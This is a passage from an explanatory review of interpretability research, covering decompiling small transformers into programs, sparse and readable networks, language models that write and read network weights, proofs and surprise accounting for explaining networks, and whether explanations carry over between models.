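The first stage is of little use alone. One four-layer network, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, was translated into a program of 16,201,616 lines. The deletions reduced it to three lines, the same number left for a one-layer network whose translation started at 56. The three-line program uses attention to average over the whole string, which gives each character's share, and outputs the character with the largest share. For "abaca" the shares are 0.6 for a and 0.2 each for b and c.

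The program for sorting is less obvious. To sort 10, 15, 4 and 9, the network first picks the smallest number, 4. It then attends to the numbers larger than the last one it wrote, and most strongly to the smallest of these, 9. A layer of neurons turns this uneven attention into a definite choice. After the network writes 15, no larger number is left, so attention spreads out over the list, which causes the same neurons to end the output.

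Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as copying and sorting. Others used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule, such as correctly nested brackets. They counted a decompilation as a success if the program matched all of the network's predictions on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

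| | Handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

For each task, the researchers kept the network that handled longer inputs best, so these are favourable cases. They are still good evidence that ordinary training can produce short, readable algorithms. Lillicrap and Kording had given reasons to doubt this for networks that recognise images.

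The failures are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues treat them as a finding about transformers, because a network that breaks down on longer inputs probably relies on many rules of thumb that no short program could express. That may be true of those six tasks, but on five languages the network did handle longer inputs and the method still found no short program. They acknowledge that the method can miss one, for instance when a linear operation can't replace the rescaling steps, as happened with brackets nested up to three deep. A failed decompilation is therefore weak evidence that no short program exists.

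They don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because its training data is so varied, but it might contain short programs for particular tasks. The program they extracted for copying a string without repeated tokens is the same induction mechanism that other researchers have found in real language models.

### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to change the network so that there is less to untangle. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a "Discrete Transformer" designed this way. An ordinary transformer mixes many quantities in one long list of numbers, but this one stores each quantity separately and never overwrites it. Its attention can only copy a number from one position to another. Small groups of neurons do the arithmetic, with each group usually receiving just two numbers. Early in training, the network can blend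 several choices of what to copy or combine, but training gradually forces it to settle on one.

To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues first check whether each attention head always looks a fixed number of places back, or always finds the largest or smallest number nearby. For each group of neurons, they search automatically for a formula that fits its inputs and outputs. They then work backwards from the answer, substituting these rules and formulas until only the original inputs remain.

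One task was to report whether exactly one of the last two bits, a and b, is 1. The extracted code was full of coefficients such as 0.41 and 3.57, but it simplified to a + b − 2ab, which is exactly right. If both bits are 1, for example, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. On 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs were 100 per cent accurate to two decimal places. On the other four, they scored 99 per cent for adding binary numbers, 98 per cent for balanced parentheses, 67 per cent for dividing by three and 2 per cent for a simulation of magnetism. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express, so the success rate would be lower on an unselected set.

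The design also influences which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, a and b, the network normally computed b + max(0, a − b). When Zhang and colleagues removed the groups of neurons, the network learned to find the larger number with attention and copy it. Both programs are correct and each describes the network it came from, but we couldn't learn from either one how an ordinary transformer does the task.

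OpenAI's weight-sparse models, the source of the quotation-mark circuit described earlier, stay closer to an ordinary transformer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained them on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

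Gao and colleagues needed roughly a day of a researcher's work to interpret each circuit by hand. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to mean that one list is inside another. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists. If the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, two opening brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, the same as one among five, but two among forty average only 0.05. The model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

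One of the networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled also works with averages but avoids this error. It checks brackets nested up to four deep, and it allows another opening bracket only if

share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of start markers

Every text has exactly one start marker. As the text grows, all three shares shrink together, so the comparison is still correct. "It counts the brackets" would be a fair summary of both networks, but one of them counts badly, and only someone who had to write out the counting step would notice.

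Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is also an unsolved problem. Parts of a readable circuit may also have other uses. The quotation-mark circuit, for example, uses nine of the 41 connections that its main components have to the rest of the network. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* therefore examines single weights over all the training data instead of one task at a time, and uses a language model to automate the work.

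### Language models that write weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model could write the weights of a small network itself. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a network that plays a miniature version of Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Astra had to give all 20,486 weights in a single reply and could not run code or test the result. The network scored 517, while a network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of ordinary training. Better-tuned training can probably score far higher than 25.

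Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute started to repeat the experiments the next day. Their paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), reports Breakout scores of 514, 550 and 307. To test whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data, the team also asked it for networks to play versions of the game with left and right swapped or the board upside down. Astra's standard network scored almost nothing on these versions, while the networks it wrote for them averaged 515.

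Goworek and colleagues conclude that Astra first designs a program and then translates it into weights. Slightly older models could already design the program. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its networks scored only about 31. Astra's weights also look designed. Training gives nearly every weight a small value, whereas the MIT team's Astra network had only 815 nonzero weights, some as large as 1,000, which made its neurons work like on/off switches.

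The Turing team then had Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately decompile a Breakout network that Astra had written into Python. Both models received the weights and the game's source code. They could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both of the resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models also agreed on how the network works, and their account matched the design Astra had given when writing it. Two neurons record the ball's direction, four compute the column where it will come down, and the next layer moves the paddle to that column, all without using any information about the bricks.

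Handwritten digits were much harder than Breakout. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a digit classifier under the same conditions, without seeing any images. Its three networks averaged 50 per cent accuracy, against 97 per cent for a trained network of the same shape. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82 per cent. Astra's networks were built to detect strokes, loops and bars, and they recognised 0s and 1s fairly well but only about a fifth of 9s. Breakout has a short rule that Astra could write down. Most people can recognise a 9, but few could write down a rule that separates it from every possible 4 and 7.

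Takehi and colleagues also used Astra to repair a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Changing 0.016 per cent of its weights raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the model had been getting stuck in loops on long answers. The edit fixed that fault but did not make the model better at mathematics. It is still the kind of repair that Gurushankar and Grover had in mind, but Astra could use Python and run the model while it worked.

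In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praises the MIT team for publishing complete logs but warns that their eight experiments are not equally strong. Some rest on thousands of trials, and others on three or four correct answers to toy problems. The Turing study is also limited because it took three days, most of its results come from one to five runs, and the models it evaluates wrote most of its code.

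### Reading networks that nobody wrote

Decompiling a network that Astra designed resembles Alex's work on the Jane Street puzzle because both had a design to recover, which a trained network may not have. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra could identify from a trained network's weights alone which game it plays, and the Turing team confirmed this. Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights.

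Plotting the weights is an easier way to get this result than tracing the algorithm. Each input to these networks corresponds to one square of the board and one labelled kind of object, such as "agent" or "obstacle". Training barely changes the weights from squares where that kind of object never appears. Goedecke plotted the size of the weights for each square with three lines of Python, and the plots show Breakout's paddle as a row along the bottom and the layout of Pac-Man's maze.

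Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment, and showed each one to Astra three times. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player hits moles that pop up in nine holes by choosing the action that normally means "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. It did not discover how the player hits a mole, and described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

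In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described an agent moving down past moving hazards to a moving target, but it called the game Frogger all three times and never worked out that the ship fires the hazards.

Astra did better in one run on a shooting game in which the player never leaves the middle row and the "up" and "down" actions fire shots. It reasoned that these actions had strong weights even though the player never moved up or down, so they must do something else, and it suggested shooting with 64 per cent confidence. This was a real inference about the game's mechanics, but Astra missed it in the other two runs.

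*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) is more sceptical, pointing out that a network's shape can reveal its task before anyone reads a weight. A network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs probably classifies CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The paper tested a language model without tools and concluded that it recognises familiar patterns in weights, but found no evidence that it can trace the computation of an arbitrary network. Recognition alone can't explain the Whac-A-Mole result, since the Turing team had only just trained that network. An earlier version used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But Astra could have found them from little more than the first layer of weights, and knowing where the moles appear doesn't reveal the algorithm.

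### Enough for the task, or used by the network?

Astra wrote its Breakout networks from the rules of the game. Their scores prove that moving the paddle to where the ball will land is enough to play well, but they are not evidence that a trained Breakout network does the same.

The modular addition networks show how large this gap can be. A short program can implement the Clock algorithm and get all 12,769 sums modulo 113 right. The program would be correct even if no trained network used the algorithm, and according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, none does. Writing the program shows that the steps are complete and consistent. To find out whether a network takes those steps, researchers have to match parts of the program with parts of the network, as causal abstraction requires.

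Networks compiled from programs can also be poor models of trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) reports that Tracr's transformers differ from ordinarily trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share neurons. It therefore provides networks trained to carry out a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinarily trained networks. Researchers can use these networks to check whether a method for finding circuits finds the right one.

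One way to test for a match is to replace part of the original network with its rebuilt version. Nanda and colleagues' formula for most of their network's neurons passed this test. The rest of the network had to use the formula's output, so a formula suited only to another way of adding would probably have failed. The three-neuron copy of the distance network fails the test because none of its neurons could replace the original's max(0, y − x).

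Gao and colleagues apply a version of the test to whole layers. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, together with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. The bridges let them run hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and they trained the sparse model so that these hybrids would behave like the ordinary model. This is stricter than matching outputs, but their results are preliminary, and the bridges could perform some of the computation themselves, as any powerful translation can.

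Decompilation has an advantage here because it starts from the network. In the RASP method, every variable in the enormous initial program corresponds to a specific path through the transformer. Each simplification can weaken that correspondence, since the researchers keep a change if the outputs still mostly match. The final programs are still better evidence about the network than a program written from scratch, but some of their steps may be simpler than what the network does.

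A program can match a network on every real input and still fail to describe what the network does on other inputs. When the Turing team's models decompiled Astra's Breakout network, their programs matched it even on boards that could never occur in a game, because its neurons are always fully on or fully off. Opus 5.5 also wrote a Breakout network, with much smaller weights. The programs decompiled from that network matched it in every game state tested, but on impossible boards its neurons can be partly on, and the programs' rules no longer describe what it does.

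## How can one tell whether a network has been fully explained?

An explanation can hold up under every intervention researchers try and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues' circuit accounts for part of what GPT-2 does with names, but its test scores don't show how much is left to find. Some researchers have proposed a stricter standard, under which a complete explanation must let someone deduce the network's accuracy without testing the network.

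A deduction of this kind takes a few lines for the distance network described earlier. Suppose x and y are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x − y also follows a bell curve, with variance 2, and the average of max(0, x − y) is 1/√π, or about 0.564. The other neuron has the same average, so the network's average output is about 1.13. Estimating this average by running the network on 100 random pairs would typically give an error of about 0.09, and wouldn't show why the average is 1.13.

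### Proving a lower bound

The strictest version of this idea requires a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

Each network has a single attention head and no layers of neurons. The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the input 30, 30, 30, 31, the three 30s together get about 0.87 times as much attention as the 31, so the network outputs 31 if the head copies all numbers equally well. Four 30s would get 1.16 times as much attention as the 31.

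Each proof establishes a minimum share of inputs that a network gets right. The proofs consist mostly of calculations with the weights, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by counting its arithmetic operations.

| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
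| Nothing | 0 | 0% |

The first proof runs the network on all 16,777,216 inputs and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the same procedure would work for any network on any task with a finite number of inputs, so someone could check every line without learning that this network uses attention to compare sizes.

The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 40 and the last is 12. If the network is right whenever the only other number is 5, and also whenever it is 9, then it must be right on 5, 9, 40, 12, because a mixture of 5 and 9 can't do more harm than the worse of the two. This leaves about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number to check. To save more work, the proof assumes the numbers are in the worst order each time, which lowers the guarantee to 95.3 per cent.

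The third proof also uses the explanation of the attention head. Attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last, so the proof can group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for that group.

### Does a shorter proof take more understanding?

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and estimated how much each left unexplained by counting the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour. The first proof leaves about a billion, one for each of the 64 logits on every input, while the second leaves about 16,000 and the third about 8,000. Shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained, partly because a proof that requires more lookups takes longer.

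Comparing proofs of the same type and length gives more persuasive evidence. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size, which is closer to the truth for some of the 151 networks than for others. The guarantee tended to be higher for networks where this assumption was more accurate, and the explanation therefore more faithful.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using proofs to grade explanations that researchers have found in other ways. It treats a proof's bound as a measure of the explanation's accuracy and the proof's length as a measure of its simplicity. Researchers have since applied the method to networks that learned group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about their networks, which were very simple.

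A low guarantee is also hard to interpret. The third proof guarantees only 70.2 per cent accuracy for networks that are almost always right, but the explanation may still be right about the other 30 per cent of inputs. The distance network shows how such a gap can arise. If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 9, each neuron can reach 9, so a proof that bounds each neuron separately can establish only that the output is at most 18. The true maximum is 9, because the two neurons are never active together.

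Anyone can supply the missing fact in that example, but a trained network may have no such fact, only many small errors that happen to cancel. Gross and colleagues found they could simplify the product of several weight matrices with little error. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up.

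### From worst cases to best guesses

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, supported this research but thinks that proofs are too strict for large networks. The main objection in its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* is that it is hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but 1/10 is the sensible estimate because nobody has found a pattern in the digits.

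The Center wants to reason about networks in the same way. It treats the parts of a network as unrelated until someone finds a relation between them, and then revises its estimate. It calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from the network's structure rather than from samples of its behaviour. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) worked out such an estimate of the accuracy of a network that finds the largest number in a list. According to the Center, the estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But such estimates guarantee nothing, because the true accuracy may be higher or lower if the researcher has missed a relation between two parts.

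### Surprise accounting

Without a proof, researchers need another way to judge how much an explanation explains. The Center does this in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads has 1 bit and two heads in a row have 2. The formula for an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on but does not explain. The second measures how surprising the network's behaviour remains to someone who knows the explanation.

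The Center illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It has eight true-or-false inputs, which feed two halves joined by a final gate. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation mentions | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
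| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR makes each TRUE output less surprising. The other two patterns together show that the bottom half of the circuit always gives the opposite of the top half. For any input, one half must be TRUE, so the final OR gate must output TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates hardly reduces the total until the researcher also notices the pattern of AND and OR gates, so a low score for a partial explanation doesn't show that the researcher is pursuing the wrong explanation.

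By this measure, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. So even if Lillicrap and Kording are right that image recognition has no compact description, a network that had memorised the necessary facts could still have a long but full explanation.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, defines full understanding of a network as having a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. For example, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would do as well as the trained one, training supplied 40 bits. The useful coincidences in a network's weights come from training, so an explanation that needs more coincidences than training could have supplied probably leaves out a pattern that connects some of them.

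The Center could be confident that its explanation of the circuit missed nothing, because its researcher had generated the top half at random and derived the bottom half from it. Nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation went into a trained network. The space needed to store the weights gives an upper limit, but it may be far too high. So although the definition is clear, it is hard to show that an explanation meets it.

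### Competing with random sampling

The Center's other test, which is easier to apply, compares a mechanistic estimate with one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, for instance, testing it on 10,000 random inputs typically gives an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of that figure.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, the researchers conjecture that deduction can always do at least as well. They call this the matching sampling principle. In its first version, it holds that every architecture has an estimation procedure, and every setting of the weights has an explanation, for which

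(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The procedure may take about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs, and the explanation may be at most about as long as the list of weights. The right-hand side is the average squared error that sampling would have.

This version has a loophole, because the "explanation" could just state the right answer. To close it, the Center gives the network a second input, chosen at random, that changes the question. The same explanation has to serve for all these questions, and the procedure has to match sampling on average over them. A short explanation can't contain a separate answer to each question.

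The argument for the principle is that large discrepancies have causes. Suppose a circuit has 100 true-or-false inputs, and a simple calculation suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49 per cent of the time. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, that gap is too big to be chance. If it arises because some gates share inputs, the explanation can include this fact and the procedure can correct for it. If instead only ten of the inputs matter, a gap of one percentage point could easily be chance, but the procedure can check all 1,024 combinations once it is given those ten.

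The procedure must also be mechanistic, which is harder to define. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives a rule of thumb in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), which is that a mechanistic procedure should never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but 100 trial inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic procedure can use the results for those 100 inputs, but must keep its estimate of 0 for the rest until it has a structural reason to change it. Winer concedes that the Center has no clear definition of "mechanistic", so the principle can't yet be stated as a precise mathematical conjecture. Researchers can still test whether a particular method beats sampling.

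### A network with ten parameters

Researchers can try out these standards on AlgZoo, a collection of small trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Those the Center has studied longest are recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these has two neurons and reads two numbers, x and then y. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network has to report where the smaller number is. The Center's analysis shows how to write a perfect version by hand, using only the weights 1 and −1:

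1. After reading x, the neurons hold max(0, x) and max(0, −x).
2. After reading y, they hold max(0, y − x) and max(0, x − y). The first neuron adds y, subtracts its own old value and adds the other neuron's old value, which comes to y − x. The second does the reverse.
3. The logit for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or y − x. The logit for the second position is x − y.

If the inputs are 7 and then 4, the neurons hold 7 and 0 after the first input, and 0 and 3 after the second. The logits are −3 and 3, so the network correctly outputs the second position. Its final neurons are the same two as in the distance network, but it subtracts one from the other instead of adding them.

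The trained network follows this pattern with less tidy weights. The researchers first rescaled its neurons so that the weights on the incoming numbers were exactly 1 and −1, which doesn't change the outputs. They then looked at the second logit minus the first, which should be positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger. It always has the form

D = ax − by

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. When x is positive, there are three cases:

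| Size of y | Active neurons after reading y | Sign of D |
|---|---|---|
| Well below x | Second only | Always positive, as it should be |
| Close to x | Both | Right if a and b are equal |
| Well above x | First only | Always negative, as it should be |

There are three similar cases when x is negative. The network can therefore go wrong only in the two cases where both neurons are active, and for these, training has made a and b equal to within about one part in 2,048. If a is larger than b by that much, the network wrongly ranks 1 above 1.0001, but it ranks 1 and 1.001 correctly.

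The error rate follows from some geometry. If we plot each pair of inputs as a point, the correct boundary between the two answers is the line y = x. The network's boundary near it is y = (a/b)x, whose slope differs by 1/2,048. Near 45°, this changes the angle by half as much, or 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong in the thin wedge between the two lines, and there is one wedge for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. The inputs come from a bell curve, which makes every direction from the centre equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle:

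2 × (1/4,096) ÷ 2π = 1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs to reach the same precision.

The Center then counts the surprise:

| What the researchers checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
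| Whether a or b is larger in each of the four safe cases | 4 |
| That a and b agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two cases | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The third row follows from the second, so 36 would be a fairer total, but the Center only claims "around 40". The estimate is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains once someone knows the explanation.

The Center thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that selected the network, since training probably had to bring a and b together to get such high accuracy. It is therefore fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands the network. That seems reasonable for ten weights and six cases, though the conclusion rests on a judgement about training rather than a measurement.

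### Networks with 32 and 432 parameters

Checking every case soon becomes impossible, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps the network takes. An explanation that listed them all would need more bits than the weights.

The Alignment Research Center next studied a network with four neurons and 32 parameters that finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat several cases as one. They produced two estimates, which require different amounts of computation and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The Center thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. The analysis also led to a handwritten network that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

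The third network has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and is 95.3 per cent accurate on lists of ten numbers. The researchers understood some of its neurons. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, together track the largest number so far, provided it is positive. After the network reads 3, 5 and 8, neuron 2 holds about 5, the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds about 3, the amount by which 8 exceeds it. If the next number is 6, neuron 2 adds the two values to get 8, and neuron 4 computes max(0, 6 − 8) = 0.

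Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the difference between the largest number so far and the latest one. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. These differences are useful because once you leave out the largest number in a list, the largest remaining number is the second-largest.

The researchers extended this idea to a handwritten network that computes the largest remaining number for each of the ten possible omissions. It is 99 per cent accurate, better than the trained network, but it uses 22 neurons instead of 16, and most of the trained neurons have no counterpart in it. The descriptions of the first five trained neurons are only approximate, and the other 11 mostly have dense connections that nobody had untangled. Like Astra's Breakout networks, the handwritten network shows only that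 its method is good enough for the task. A full explanation would have to account for why the trained network gets 4.7 per cent of lists wrong, which the handwritten network can't do.

The Center challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, as efficiently as sampling does. A single estimate could be right by luck, so the Center suggested testing each method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights.

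Readers soon made some progress. Keane sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and found that neuron 7 compares new inputs with the largest number so far, which agrees with the Center's account. But Keane wrote that this description of the network was incomplete. Nobody seems to have met the challenge since. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described good estimates for trained networks as difficult "even for tiny models". That month, Winer wrote that the Center did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

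### Starting from random networks

The Center has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of networks with random weights. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and more complicated statistics of the activations layer by layer. This extends the calculation for the distance network to many layers, where the activations no longer follow a bell curve exactly.

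For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more efficient than sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and certain kinds of neuron, the method beats sampling when the layers are wide enough and the required precision is high enough.

A random network has no learned algorithm, so this result doesn't explain how any trained network works. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares it to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, and Hilton expects this to be much harder.

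Even random networks are difficult when they have many layers. The Center's contest, which began in June 2026, rewarded the best estimates, whatever the method, and its first phase used networks 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey from August, found that sampling-based methods did best among the published entries. Tracking only averages and variances through the layers gave a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling. The leading entrants published nothing, so their methods are unknown. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase, which closed in October, used networks four times as wide and half as deep. These wider, shallower networks should suit the Center's methods better.

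### Explanations that nobody can read

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, considers whether larger networks can be explained. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, solves a given type of maths problem, but nobody can deduce the figure from how the model works. Christiano thinks it very likely that an explanation exists, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of a computation. The Center also hopes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, but Christiano thinks this is less than 50 per cent likely. He puts the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent.

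Christiano hopes that an automatic search like the one used in training could find these explanations, without people having to study the weights as they did for the ten-parameter network. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center expects that an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. Another algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. The Center wants such estimates mainly to find out how often a network will fail in rare and dangerous ways, which doesn't require anyone to follow the reasoning. It calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but says it may not be "interpretability".

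If this worked, a network could have a full explanation that no person understood. Engineers could use it to deduce how often a language model adds two numbers correctly and still not know whether the model carries the 1. Similarly, someone who checks a zero-knowledge proof learns that a statement is true without learning why.

One can also understand a network without fully explaining it. Gross and colleagues' networks attend most to the largest number and copy it. Someone who knows this understands a good deal about how they work, even though the shortest useful proofs based on that knowledge guarantee only about 70 per cent accuracy.

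## Does the explanation carry over to other networks and tasks?

Gross and colleagues' networks attend most to the largest number. Knowing this helps someone understand another network only if that network works in a similar way. An explanation can carry over if researchers find the same algorithm in another network, adapt the idea behind it to another task, or use the idea to build or repair something.

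Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features or algorithms. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) point out in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if it is true, what researchers learn from small networks will apply to the large ones that people use. Otherwise, researchers should concentrate on automated methods that can interpret large networks directly.

### Induction heads

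The best-known candidate for a universal algorithm is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a text begins "the salt marsh floods, and the salt". A transformer can predict "marsh" as the next token in three steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer gives each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "marsh" now has the record "salt".
2. At the second "salt", the induction head looks for an earlier position whose record matches the current token, and finds "marsh".
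3. The induction head copies the token at that position to the output, which raises the logit for "marsh".

The method needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer. It doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it works equally well on names, code and nonsense.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported induction heads in transformers of many sizes. They proposed that these heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. Their evidence was much stronger for small models than for large ones. Induction heads seem to recur, and one of the programs Huang and colleagues decompiled works the same way. But the standard explanation scored low under causal scrubbing, which suggests that its three steps leave out much of what a particular network does.

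### The same features in rotated coordinates

Two networks can use the same algorithm and have very different activations. Suppose one network stores x and y in two neurons, while another stores y in the first neuron and −x in the second. If x is 7 and y is 4, the first network holds 7 and 4, and the second holds 4 and −7. Plotted as points, the second pair is the first rotated by 90 degrees around the origin. The second network stores the same information, but a tool that reads x from the first neuron would give 4 instead of 7.

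In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that separately trained transformers also differ in this way, but with a rotation in many more dimensions. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's activations down into features. An encoder detects which features are present, and a decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction for each feature. Researchers often compare two models by training an autoencoder on each and checking whether the decoders contain similar directions. By this measure, McCann's models looked almost identical, with matches for at least 98 per cent of features at some layers.

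McCann then applied one model's autoencoder to another model's activations. A reconstruction scores 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it is no better than always giving the average, and negative if it is worse. McCann aligned two models by finding the rotation that brought their activations closest together on a single batch of text.

| Models | Score before alignment | Score after alignment |
|---|---|---|
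| Five small transformers that track nested brackets (104,448 parameters) | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters) | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The rotations between the Pythia models were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, which suggests that separate training runs have no preferred coordinates in common.

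This is good evidence that the coordinates differ, but weaker evidence that the features are the same. In a related test on the small transformers, random noise with the right averages and correlations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, so a high score doesn't require the right features. A stricter test checks whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, rotation raised this average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, which is still far from a match. The close match between the decoders is also puzzling. If the models differ by a random rotation, their feature directions should too, and random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

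McCann also set four pass marks for an explanation of one of the small transformers. The explanation was a simplified version of the network's own weights, with a role assigned to each part. McCann then applied it to four other networks, which had the same input and output weights but were otherwise trained separately.

| What must match | Pass mark | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
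| Output probabilities | Difference below 0.0001 | 0.00017 (narrow fail) | Three pass |
| Weights | Error below 0.001 | 0 (trivial pass) | 0.26 to 0.30 (all fail) |
| Effects of patching parts | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 (trivial pass) | 0.52 to 0.69 (all fail) |
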